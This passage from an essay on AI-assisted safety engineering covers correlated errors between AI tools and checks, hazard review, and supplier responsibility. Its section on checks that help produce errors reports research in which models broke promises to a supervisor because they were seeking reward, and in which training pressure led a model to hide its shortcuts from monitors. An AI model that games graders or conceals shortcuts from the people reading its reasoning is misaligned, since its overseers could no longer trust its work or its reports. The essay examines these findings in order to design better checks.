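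The models' comments were more useful than their marks. The infusion pump's case included a claim that its designers had dealt with the danger of overinfusion, but no argument or evidence supported it. DeepSeek-R1 pointed this out and suggested what evidence to add. Gemini also noticed the gap, but wrongly reported the same problem with a claim about underinfusion, apparently because both claims had the label G3. None of the models could consistently identify claims that their authors had left unfinished. The models found at least half of the duplicated labels, but a short conventional program would find all of them every time. They also criticized supporting documents they had not been given.

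Yu and colleagues had no agreed list of the real flaws, so they could not calculate what share the models caught or how many of the flaws they reported were false alarms. Instead, one expert on the team rated every review for informativeness, coherence and usefulness, so the ratings reflect one person's opinion of the reviews. Yu and colleagues conclude that people still have to refine the reviews.

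In an older experiment, *CoDefeater*, Gohar, Lutz and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-3.5's defeaters with a list written by people. The claims concerned the Large Hadron Collider's protection system and a small drone's battery. GPT-3.5 completely missed only 17 of the 123 defeaters on the list. Many of the 17 questioned an assumption behind the claim. One collider claim, for instance, depended on detecting the loss of a 10 MHz signal. The human analysts had asked whether this was the right signal to monitor, since a similar one could falsely indicate that all was well. GPT-3.5 raised other problems but did not question the choice of signal.

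GPT-3.5 also suggested five plausible dangers to the drone's battery that nobody had listed, including bird attacks, which the drone would use up power to avoid. The model is now obsolete, and a current one would presumably question more assumptions, but even GPT-3.5 was worth consulting for extra objections. None of this evidence supports treating a safety case as sound because a model raised no objections.

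### When the AI is right and the experts are wrong

Most of these studies use experts as the standard for judging the AI. Recent work in theoretical physics shows how that can fail. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations in *TheoPhysEval*, each of which would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and programming tools, got 49 right, for under $3 each on average. Without web access it got 46, as did Claude Opus 5.5 with or without it.

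Astra's answers to several other problems were right, though they seemed wrong at first. The physicists who had supplied those problems found subtle errors in their own solutions when they looked again. If this had happened in an engineering firm, a reviewer who trusted the experts' figures would have rejected correct work.

Each model attempted the problems only once, and with one failure in 50, the true failure rate on similar problems could be as high as about 9%. This is still much better than most human calculation, and it gives less reason to assume that an AI's numbers are the weak point in a design. The AI may now be better than a person at checking well-defined calculations.

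The remaining errors are familiar from design offices. On one problem, Opus took its starting data from a published paper instead of using the data in the question. Gemini and another model used five-dimensional formulas on a four-dimensional problem. An engineer makes the same kind of mistake by reusing the loads from last year's platform. Chandra and colleagues also found after the runs that two of their questions had not fully specified which conventions to use, so they accepted more than one answer. Even specialists who were trying to write unambiguous questions found it difficult.

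### Why missing hazards are harder to check

The physics problems had numerical answers that nobody could guess. If an AI and an engineer separately calculate a wall thickness of 58.3 mm, their agreement is strong evidence for that figure, unless they made the same mistake. If they disagree, at least one of them is wrong and they know which quantity to recheck, which is how the physicists found their own errors.

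A hazard list has no such test. If an engineer and an AI both list the same 30 hazards, the team can be fairly confident that those 30 matter, but it has learned little about whether there are others, because comparing the lists can't reveal a hazard missing from both. A team also can't get a score like Astra's 49 out of 50 for a new plant, because the total number of hazards is unknown.

Chandra and colleagues note that physicists first construct a theory, then choose a good question and turn it into a calculation, so a problem with a checkable answer appears only late in the work. Similarly, before anyone calculates the wall thickness of a pressure vessel, someone has to decide what it will contain, how hot it could get and which failures to guard against. The problems at Sleipner A came from decisions made before and after the calculation.

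None of this proves that current AI is bad at finding hazards. A 2026 model might well find more than most engineers would. Chandra and colleagues say that, in their experience, agents asked for new problems dwell on details a physicist would find uninteresting and are not good at changing direction when a problem proves too hard, though they stress that they cannot quantify these impressions. In a safety case, a company could show an assessor that its AI calculates accurately, but it would have much less evidence that its hazard list is complete.

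### Checks the domain side can rely on

The evidence best supports having the engineer independently recalculate a value the AI states. For a relief valve, the engineer would work out the required capacity from the process conditions and write it down before looking at the AI's figure. Checking only the AI's arithmetic would not be enough, because an AI that started from the wrong flow rate could do every later step correctly. The physics results suggest that if the two figures disagree, the engineer should also check their own work, not just correct the AI's.

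Conventional programs also reliably check exact rules, such as that a pressure stays within its limit, every value has a unit and every claim has supporting evidence. Companies have little reason to use a language model for these checks. Conventional programs don't detect a dangerous combination of individually acceptable readings unless an engineer has written a rule for it. Tests and simulations similarly provide strong evidence of how code behaves in the situations they cover.

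Reading an AI's draft is a weaker check. Experts working on familiar tasks will probably catch many wrong entries, though no study shows how many, and there is little reason to expect them to catch most omissions this way. A HAZOP team should therefore work through the guidewords and record its own hazards before anyone opens the AI's list. This recommendation rests on experiments in other fields, since nobody has tested it on a HAZOP team, but its worst likely effect is some extra work time. A language model can then look for gaps in the team's list, but the company should not let it approve anything.

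Some errors are not visible in the document. Tetteh and colleagues applied STPA to their own AI tool for hazard analysis and found dangers such as unlogged calls to the model, or two parts of an analysis coming from different model versions without anyone knowing. A reviewer could read both parts closely and find nothing wrong. A domain method such as STPA works well here if engineers apply it to their use of the tool as well as to the product.

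Companies can also test their own reviewers by planting errors in AI drafts. To claim with 95% confidence that reviewers catch at least 95% of such errors, a company would have to plant 59 and see all of them caught, or plant 93 and see all but one caught. A small firm that planted ten and saw all ten caught could claim, with the same confidence, only that its reviewers catch at least about 74%. The planted errors have to resemble the AI's real ones, and a fault catalogue like the one Nouri and colleagues compiled would be a good source. Someone must also keep a list of the planted errors and remove every one before the document leaves the office.

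## Do the checks fail independently of the AI?

Suppose a company knows that its AI gets 5% of relief-valve sizes wrong and that a second program, which recalculates every valve, also gets 5% wrong. Both will be wrong on as few as 0.25% of valves, or one in 400, only if the second program is no more likely to fail on the valves the AI got wrong than on the others. Every way of dividing safety work between AI and the engineering domain relies on something like this independence, because a second layer adds little safety if it fails in the same cases as the first.

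### What a shared weakness costs

If the AI's error rate is *p*, the check's is *q*, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, then

P(both wrong) = *pq* + ρ√(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*))

The correlation is 0 if the failures are unrelated and 1 if the AI and the check always fail together. With both error rates at 5% and a correlation of 0.4, the probability that both are wrong is 0.0025 + 0.4 × 0.0475 = 0.0215. That is 2.15% of valves, nearly nine times the 0.25% expected if the failures were independent. The check is then wrong on 43% of the valves the AI gets wrong, although its overall error rate is still 5%. The guard argument therefore requires a miss rate measured on the AI's own errors.

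Lowering the correlation can help as much as a large gain in accuracy. If it fell from 0.4 to 0.1, the joint error rate would fall by two-thirds, to about 0.7%. To get the same result with the correlation still at 0.4, the company would have to cut both error rates from 5% to about 1.8%. But vendors advertise accuracy, and buyers will rarely find a figure for how often two products fail together.

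A company can detect a large correlation using 1,000 past jobs with known answers. It would expect both programs to be wrong on two or three of them if they failed independently, and on about 21 if the correlation were 0.4. Proving that joint failures are extremely rare would take millions of jobs, just as testing a controller that rarely fails takes millions of hours. For this reason, Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical software needs. They also thought the subjective arguments for independence were too weak to treat it as an axiom.

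### Programs written separately, in 1986 and 2026

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more.

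Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, whereas independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed together. Programmers at both universities made the same mistakes, and the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of them.

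In one shared mistake, more than one student forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as 0. Knight and Leveson blamed a poor grasp of geometry, not the specification. About half of all the faults they found involved two or more programs. One explanation they offer is that compilers and ordinary tests remove the unusual mistakes and leave the ones that many people make. If so, a firm that checks its AI's work well should expect the errors it misses to be more alike than the ones it catches.

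Knight and Leveson were cautious about generalizing from one small program. They wrote that separate versions might still help, but by less than the theory of independent failures predicts. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two accused them of misdescribing it.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students, using the same specification, five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those made no mistakes on the million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently. That is about 3.7 times the expected number, compared with ten times for the students' programs, but the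 ratio depends heavily on which programs are grouped together. For the 13 Pascal programs alone, it was 155.

Most of the joint failures came from one shortcut. The programs had to work out whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many did this by calculating the circle through all three points. When the points are nearly in a line, that circle is huge, even though a much smaller one would contain them. The shortcut appeared in products from several companies and in all three languages.

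Ron and colleagues also calculated the correlation ρ between the failures of pairs of programs. In 158 pairs, the programs came from different agent systems and each failed at least once. In 87 of these, ρ was exactly 1, so both programs failed on the same inputs. A company that bought its design tool from one vendor and its checking tool from another could easily have ended up with such a pair.

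Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about 0.3. Most of the benefit came from outvoting the worst programs, since the worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst trio 419 times. So separate versions protect fairly well against one unusually bad result, but poorly against a misconception that most of them share.

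### When language models agree on a wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one large set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would have given 33%.

The 60% is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so it is not the correlation in the formula. It matters when a company accepts an answer because two models agree. If both were wrong on 2.15% of jobs and gave the same wrong answer in 60% of those, comparing their answers would miss errors in about 1.3% of all jobs. The rate could be quite different for an engineering calculation, which has far more than three possible wrong answers.

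More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. This makes it harder for a firm to use two excellent models to check each other. A model's brand is also a poor guide to whether its errors will differ from another's. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

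They also had strong models grade weaker ones. The graders overrated nearly all of them, because a grader that makes the same mistake marks it as correct. An engineering firm that uses one model to measure another's error rate could therefore base its calculation on too low a figure.

These models are now old, but the pattern has lasted. In an October 2026 test of legal knowledge, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

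Yet at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. A user who followed the majority would have been wrong on 15.7%. A user who stopped whenever any model disagreed would have accepted a wrong answer on at most 1.6%, but would also have stopped very often. Engineers have long used disagreement as a reason to stop. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. A design office can do the same because it can delay a drawing.

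### One wrong flow rate in four documents

Suppose the same AI drafts the requirement, the design, the test and the hazard analysis for a pressure vessel's relief valve. Gas enters the vessel from a high-pressure line through a control valve, normally at 10,000 kg an hour. The AI assumes that the flow can never exceed this by more than 10%.

| Document | What the AI writes | What a reviewer finds |
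|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The relief valve must pass 11,000 kg an hour at 80 bar | The figure is above the highest flow in the plant's records |
| Design | A valve rated at 12,000 kg an hour | The rating exceeds the requirement |
| Test | Simulate an inflow of 11,000 kg an hour | The pressure levels off once the valve opens |
| Hazard analysis | Excess pressure: the relief valve can pass the maximum inflow | The entry matches the other three documents |

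But the control valve could stick fully open and let in 26,000 kg of gas an hour. The relief valve would release 12,000 kg an hour, so the vessel would gain 14,000. If it held 2,000 kg of gas at 80 bar, the pressure would rise by about 9 bar in the first minute. The relief valve would release more as the pressure rose, but still only about 15,000 kg an hour at 100 bar.

A program that traced every test back to a requirement would find nothing missing. The AI made the assumption about flow once and reused it in all four documents, so the company had only one chance to get it right. If that assumption had a 5% chance of being wrong, there would be a 5% chance that all four documents contained the mistake. With an independent 5% chance for each document, all four would contain it about six times in a million.

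A separate checker would not have helped if it still relied on the flow rate in the requirement. A different model that wrote the test from the same requirement would also have simulated 11,000 kg an hour. An engineer who recalculated the valve from the requirement would have chosen much the same valve, and a bench test of the finished valve would have confirmed that it passes 12,000 kg an hour.

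An engineer would have found the error by calculating the inflow from the control valve's data sheet and the pressure in the supply line, without looking at the requirement, which would take perhaps an hour. A HAZOP team that began with the piping drawing and the guideword "too much flow" would probably have reached the same question, whereas a team that began with the AI's analysis would have found it already answered. For this hazard, the company loses little by letting one AI write both the design and the test, provided the flow figure has a separate source.

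### Errors that the check helps to produce

The wrong flow rate was an accident, but an AI's errors can also come to match a check's blind spots because the AI has adapted to the check. Suppose an AI produces 100 designs, 10 of them wrong, and an automatic check catches 8 of the 10. If an engineer corrects those 8, 2 wrong designs get through. If the AI instead revises each of the 8 until it passes, and 3 of the revisions satisfy the check without removing the fault, 5 wrong designs get through. The check is as good as before, but the AI's revisions have introduced errors that it cannot detect.

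Training can do this on a much larger scale. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader's test has a specification gap, training rewards passing the test rather than meeting its purpose.

A model may learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking and present a way to measure it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task, while the leadership of OpenAI, the model's developer, prefers honesty. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. Both copies then got a programming task that they could complete only by breaking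 a promise to a supervisor.

The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap between the two cases grew from 16 to 78 percentage points as training went on.

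This evidence doesn't prove that a design assistant on sale today would behave that way, because the versions were unfinished, the model is old, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than others. The larger problem for tool qualification is that a reward-seeking model and one that follows its developers' intentions behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing, so a validation suite that rewards only good engineering won't distinguish them. They might still behave differently in real work, where nobody scores most of the output.

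Companies may hope to catch such behaviour by reading the reasoning the model writes out before answering. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), includes evidence that training can weaken this check too. Google examined a small training run in which the written reasoning itself had come under training pressure. The share of its shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

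Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. If those signs track the real number, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11 to about 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often, which is fairly good evidence that the pressure caused the drop in mentions. The pressured run was not part of any product, and Google's stated policy is to avoid training directly against its monitors, as thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

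An engineering vendor could repeat the mistake with good intentions. Suppose customers complain whenever a tool reports that it assumed a flow rate instead of looking it up, so the vendor trains the tool to report fewer assumptions. The tool might look up more flow rates, or it might just stop reporting the ones it assumed. A list of assumptions is useful to a reviewer only if training doesn't reward the tool for keeping the list short.

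### If a fault is not accidental

Classical hazard analysis assumes that faults in a tool are accidental. In a fault tree, the analyst multiplies the chance that the AI undersizes a valve by the chance that the check misses the error, and adds a separate branch for causes that could make both fail. The analyst estimates the probabilities in that branch from experience, assuming that future jobs will resemble past ones.

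That assumption fails if a model behaves differently when it expects a check, or if someone has tampered with its data. Suppose a planted fault affects 10 designs out of 10,000, and the company fully verifies a random sample of 500. The sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one of the faulty designs. An accidental fault affecting as many designs would be just as hard to find, but it would usually fall on an ordinary part such as a bracket, because most parts are ordinary, while someone planting a fault could choose a critical part.

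The analyst then has to work more like a security engineer. A check that the AI can rewrite should get no credit in the fault tree, however well it has performed, because its record is little evidence of how it would perform when someone or something has a reason to defeat it. For other checks, the analyst needs to know who can change the data, the tests and the logs, and whether anyone would notice. Verification should be most thorough for the parts where an undetected error would do the most harm, with random sampling for the rest.

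Tampering need not involve the model. If someone altered the recorded strength of one steel in a shared database, an AI could use the false value in a design, and a conventional program that read the same database would confirm the result. A typing error would have the same effect. Having someone compare critical values with the steel manufacturer's certificate deals with both problems.

There seems to be no public case of a deliberate fault in an AI-drafted engineering design, while there are forty years of evidence for accidental shared errors. A firm with a limited budget should therefore deal with shared assumptions first. Keeping the AI from editing its own tests is still sensible, since it costs almost nothing.

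### What each remedy leaves in common

| Remedy | What the AI and the check may still share | Would it have caught the wrong gas flow? |
|---|---|---|
| A different AI model | Training data, common misconceptions, the requirement | Not if it started from the requirement |
| A physical test | The conditions someone chose for the test | Only with the control valve fully open |
| A calculation without AI | The inputs and the cases considered | Not unless it included the inflow |
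| A check fixed in advance | The requirement behind the check | No |
| Human analysis done first | Drawings, codes, textbooks and habits | Probably |

Adding a different model costs little enough to be worthwhile in almost any arrangement, as long as nobody treats its agreement as proof. Tan takes this position in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, which describes agreement between models as a signal that a company has to calibrate against known answers. The company should test models on its own past jobs and choose the pair that makes the fewest joint errors, which may not be the two best models. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a cheaper variant, in which several copies of one model receive slightly different inputs. This can expose an answer that changes with the wording, but not an error that the model repeats every time.

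Physical tests give the strongest evidence, because the flow through a real valve does not depend on the assumptions in any document. But people choose the test conditions, usually based on the requirement. The tests also come late. When Sleipner A's weak wall failed in a test, the owners lost the whole platform. Tests of single components and early prototypes are much cheaper, but they cannot show how the finished parts behave together.

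Conventional programs share no training data with a language model and do not adapt to it. But at Sleipner A, the program correctly solved an unsuitable model of the structure. If an AI prepares the input file for such a program, the calculation checks the AI's arithmetic but not its assumptions. An engineer should therefore personally enter the few inputs that matter most, taking them from their original sources.

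Fixing a check in advance prevents the AI, or a team behind schedule, from adjusting the test to suit the result. It does not help if the requirement is wrong, and an AI that gets unlimited attempts at a fixed check may arrive at a design whose flaws the check cannot detect. Tan's wing-spar study guarded against this with limited attempts and a hidden gate. A firm could go further and hold back some checks until the design is final.

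I would put human analysis first among the remedies for missing hazards and wrong assumptions, which the other remedies mostly don't address. But it isn't fully independent of the AI either. Language models learn from what engineers have written, and people and AI can make mistakes on the same parts of a problem. In 1986, four students made errors by comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave different results at the limited precision the task required. In 2026, some of the AI programs also made errors in how they compared angles at limited precision.

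No one seems to have measured how closely engineers' omissions match an AI's in a hazard analysis. The earlier estimate was that about two hazards were missing from both an engineer's list of 34 and an AI's list of 26, but it assumed the omissions were independent. If their correlation were 0.4, the estimate would rise to about 14.

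## Can responsibility be divided between organisations?

In the example of the wrong gas flow, the engineer who catches the error gets the right figure from the control valve's data sheet. The valve's manufacturer, which knew nothing about the pressure vessel, published the valve's maximum gas flow and left customers to work out what that meant for them. Engineering industries divide much of their safety work this way. The supplier is responsible for what it tells customers about its part, and the integrator is responsible for how it uses the part. AI suppliers could fit into the same arrangement, although they currently tell their customers much less than a valve manufacturer does.

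### Who answers for a supplier's part

Under ISO 26262, a carmaker and a supplier who share the development of a safety-related part sign a development interface agreement. It sets out who performs each safety activity, which documents they exchange and who manages safety on each side. For a brake controller, the carmaker would tell the supplier the hazards and the ASIL, and the supplier would return its safety analyses and test results.

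A supplier may also develop a part before it has a customer. The standard calls such a part a safety element out of context. The supplier has to guess how carmakers will use the part and write those guesses down as assumptions of use. The maker of a pressure sensor might assume, for example, that another system in the car will detect a frozen reading within a tenth of a second. The carmaker has to check each assumption against the actual car. If one doesn't hold, either the car or the part has to change.

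In aviation, the company that applies for an aircraft's type certificate must show that the whole aircraft meets the regulations, and must certify this in writing. Regulators approve software only as part of an aircraft, an engine or a piece of equipment, so a supplier's evidence is of little use until the applicant shows that the evidence applies to the aircraft being certified. Under the FAA's guidance on reusable software components, AC 20-148, the supplier provides a data sheet listing the component's functions, limitations, assumptions and unsolved problems.

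Medical devices often contain software that was not developed for medical use, such as a commercial operating system. IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, calls this software of unknown provenance, or SOUP. The device manufacturer has to specify what it needs the software to do, record the exact version, check any published list of faults for ones that could harm a patient, and plan for updates. The software's developer does not have to sign anything or know that the device exists.

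A nuclear licensee can delegate almost any work but remains responsible for it. US regulations let an applicant delegate its quality assurance programme to contractors only if the applicant stays responsible for the programme. In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation expects a licensee to be an "intelligent customer", with enough knowledgeable staff to judge what a contractor supplies. Before a US plant uses an ordinary commercial product for safety-related work, someone has to identify and verify the product's critical characteristics, a process called commercial-grade dedication. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has endorsed guidance that extends this process to design and analysis software.

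| Industry | What must cross the boundary | Who keeps final responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | Hazards and requirements go to the supplier; analyses, test results and assumptions of use come back | The carmaker |
| Aviation | Functions, limitations, assumptions and unsolved problems | The certificate applicant |
| Medical devices | The software's version, its known faults and the conditions it needs | The device manufacturer |
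| Nuclear power | Specifications, evidence of critical characteristics and notices of defects | The licensee |

Final responsibility stays with the integrator in all four industries, so an engineering firm can't expect to pass it to an AI supplier. But the industries differ in how much they need from the supplier. A development interface agreement requires a supplier who is willing to negotiate, and a developer with thousands of business customers is unlikely to agree on safety activities with each of them. The medical approach is a more realistic model for AI because the manufacturer can do most of the work alone. (It is only a model, since IEC 62304's rules on SOUP cover software inside the device. Code that an AI wrote for the device would count as the manufacturer's own.)

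Even so, the medical approach relies on a list of known faults, and a language model's faults are mostly tendencies rather than defects that someone can list and resolve. Commercial-grade dedication has a similar difficulty. A critical characteristic of a program that calculates stresses in pipes might be agreement with known solutions to within 1%, but nobody has agreed what the critical characteristics are for a model that drafts hazard lists.

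### Ariane 5 and a limit that nobody declared

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's orientation and movement. The system's software was practically the same as on Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

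One function in the software aligned the system before launch. It had no use on Ariane 5 after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds because the project preferred not to change software that worked. The function calculated a number related to horizontal velocity and converted it to a format with a limited range. On Ariane 4, the number always fitted. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, so the number became too large and the computer shut down, as its specification required. The backup, which ran the same software, had shut down a twentieth of a second earlier. The main computer then treated diagnostic data as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

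Engineers had considered this kind of error during the original design. They found seven variables that could cause it but protected only four, because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large margin. The Board stresses that project partners at several contractual levels made this decision jointly and also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the system's requirements. The supplier followed the specification, so it never tested the system on that trajectory. The integrator could have found the error by including the real equipment in its simulations of the whole flight. It had planned to do this, but decided in 1992 to use a software stand-in instead.

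Each side could believe that the other's work covered the danger. The Board recommended "clear cut authority and responsibility" among the partners, and argued that every mission-critical device should come with a declaration of limitation. For this system, the declaration only had to state the horizontal velocity above which it would stop, and anyone who also had the trajectory would have seen the problem.

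Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, disagrees with the Board's emphasis on software and treats the loss as a failure of system engineering. The two views are largely compatible. The error was a mismatch between a limit in the software and the rocket's trajectory, so only someone who looked at both could see it.

Like the inertial system's flights on Ariane 4, an AI design tool's good record is weak evidence of how it will perform under different conditions. A tool that has sized 1,000 relief valves for water without a mistake may still fail on a valve for a liquid that boils as it escapes. A declaration of limitation would help here too, but an AI developer would find it harder to write. The Ariane engineers knew which variables they had left unprotected because they had chosen them. Nobody chooses the limits of a language model's competence, so the developer has to find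 them by testing, without knowing which tests matter to a valve engineer.

### The 737 MAX and an assumption about pilots

The information lost on the Boeing 737 MAX was mostly about how pilots would respond to a failure. In two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the flight-control function MCAS responded to a single faulty sensor by pushing the aircraft's nose down. Boeing's safety analysis relied on pilots to recognise and counter an unwanted MCAS activation. In its safety recommendations of September 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Boeing's simulator tests had triggered the nose-down movement without the sensor failure that would cause it in service. In the accidents, that failure also set off several alarms, so the pilots had much more to deal with than the test pilots did.

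According to the final report of the US House transportation committee (2020), the assumed reaction time was four seconds. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so pilots did not know that the analysis depended on them.

Knowledge of MCAS was also divided within the FAA. During development, Boeing increased how far one MCAS activation could move the tailplane, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The US transport department's inspector general (2020) reported that the FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training said they did not. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, found that the certification documents never evaluated MCAS as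 one complete function. Each reader had only some of the information about MCAS and no obvious reason to ask for the rest.

A smaller fault involved both Boeing and a supplier. Boeing wanted every aircraft to warn the crew when its two angle sensors disagreed, but the supplier's display software gave the warning only if the airline had bought an optional indicator. Boeing discovered this in 2017 and put off correcting it. The warning would not have stopped MCAS, but Indonesia's investigators (2019) listed its absence among the factors in the first crash because the warning could have led mechanics to the faulty sensor beforehand.

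Boeing, as the certificate applicant, clearly held final responsibility throughout, but this did not ensure that the people who needed to know about the test pilot's ten-second reaction learned of it. The case also shows the risk of any safety argument that depends on how someone will react. An AI supplier that tells customers to check all output makes a similar assumption, and there is little evidence that engineers respond as assumed. An update that lets a design agent take more steps on its own resembles the change from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, because a review procedure that suited the old version may not suit the new one.

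### Four kinds of responsibility in the Tempe crash

In March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's investigation, the software kept reclassifying her and discarded her previous path each time, so it could not predict where she was going. The system had limited ability to brake and relied on a safety driver, who was distracted and intervened too late. The NTSB also reported that Uber had disabled the car's original emergency braking while its own system was driving. In simulations by Volvo, which built the car, that braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

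In *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues use the crash to distinguish four meanings of "responsible". Role responsibility means the duties that come with a position. Causal responsibility means contributing to what happened. Moral responsibility, as they use it, means that others can fairly ask you to justify what you did, which need not lead to blame. Legal responsibility means that a court can punish you or make you pay.

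| Actor | Role | Causal contribution | Morally answerable? | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated driving system | Warn of a collision | Gave a late warning | No, because it has no agency | None |
| Safety driver | Watch the road and take over | Watched too little and took over too late | Yes | Pleaded guilty to endangerment |
| Uber's self-driving unit | Assess risks, build the system, monitor drivers | Assessed risks and monitored drivers inadequately | Yes, as an institution | No criminal charge; settled the civil claim |

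The regulator also contributed by making safety assessments voluntary, and the NTSB noted that the pedestrian crossed at night, away from a crosswalk. At least five actors therefore contributed, but the only one convicted of a crime was the person with the least power over the system's design. Ryan and colleagues call such a person a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for output they did not create and may not understand well enough to correct. Within Uber they found the opposite problem, known as "many hands", in which so many people contributed that nobody outside the company could trace the inadequate risk assessment to an individual decision. Ryan and colleagues regard the settlement as a missed opportunity to test who is liable in civil law when such a system causes harm.

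They propose drawing this map before an accident. Engineers first record who has which role and what each person passes to the next. Then they apply guidewords such as "late" or "insufficient" to each task to see who would answer for the result. Their second example is an AI that predicts complications of diabetes. Its training records had more missing data for patients from deprived areas, and many clinics had compiled those records over many years. The analysis led the team to add tasks that would reduce the effect on these patients. The team suggests that a safety case could include such maps. Project managers already use charts of who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed, but these are too coarse for this purpose.

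The paper concerns AI in operation, but the method transfers easily to a design office. For the relief valve, one task would be "tell the reviewer that the flow rate is an assumption". Using the guideword "missing", the team would ask who notices if the AI doesn't do this. The AI can't answer for it. The tool vendor may never have promised such a message, and the responsible engineer may think the tool gives one. The engineer, whose personal seal is on the drawing, would then be the liability sink. Finding this in a meeting takes perhaps an hour. It is unknown whether such maps prevent accidents, since Ryan and colleagues drew one with hindsight and the other for hypothetical failures.

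### What AI suppliers promise engineers

The major developers' standard terms put nearly all the responsibility for engineering work on the customer. Anthropic's commercial terms in force in 2025 made customers responsible for judging whether output suited their purpose and whether a person should review it. Anthropic also warned customers against relying on factual statements without checking them independently, and limited its liability to roughly what the customer had paid in the previous year. Under such a cap, a firm that spent $100,000 on the model and $20 million on correcting a design could recover at most 0.5% of its loss.

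Usage policies vary more. OpenAI's October 2025 policy prohibited automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure and product safety components. Anthropic's policy that year had extra requirements for certain high-risk uses, such as legal and medical advice to consumers, but engineering was not among them. Google Cloud's terms were the strictest of the three, barring customers from using its services where a failure could be expected to cause death or serious injury, such as in the creation or operation of nuclear facilities. Read literally, that clause would stop an engineer from using a model on Google's standard terms to draft a reactor's safety analysis, even with human review.

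An assumption of use is specific enough for an engineer to check, whereas a ban or a general warning gives the engineer little information. For a valve-sizing tool, a vendor could state that it tested the tool on gases and on liquids but not on mixtures that boil, that the user must supply the highest possible inflow, and that the tool stops if that figure is missing. The system cards that developers publish with new models mostly report general ability, dangerous capabilities and misbehaviour in tests, rather than assumptions of this kind. An engineering firm could use some of this information, especially evidence that a model hides shortcuts, but could not learn from it which kinds of valve the model sizes incorrectly.

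Developers give notice of some changes. Anthropic has promised at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and customers of several developers can stay on a dated version until its retirement. Sixty days is short by engineering standards. The carmaker that had to verify about 6,000 functions to qualify its model would have to verify about 100 a day to requalify a successor in time. The promise covers only the model, so a firm that wants notice of a tool vendor's changes needs a contract with the vendor that requires it.

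Developers' safety frameworks, which commit them to test for and respond to dangerous capabilities, don't fill this gap. OpenAI's 2025 framework addressed severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic appears to draw a similar line in a draft US law shared with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

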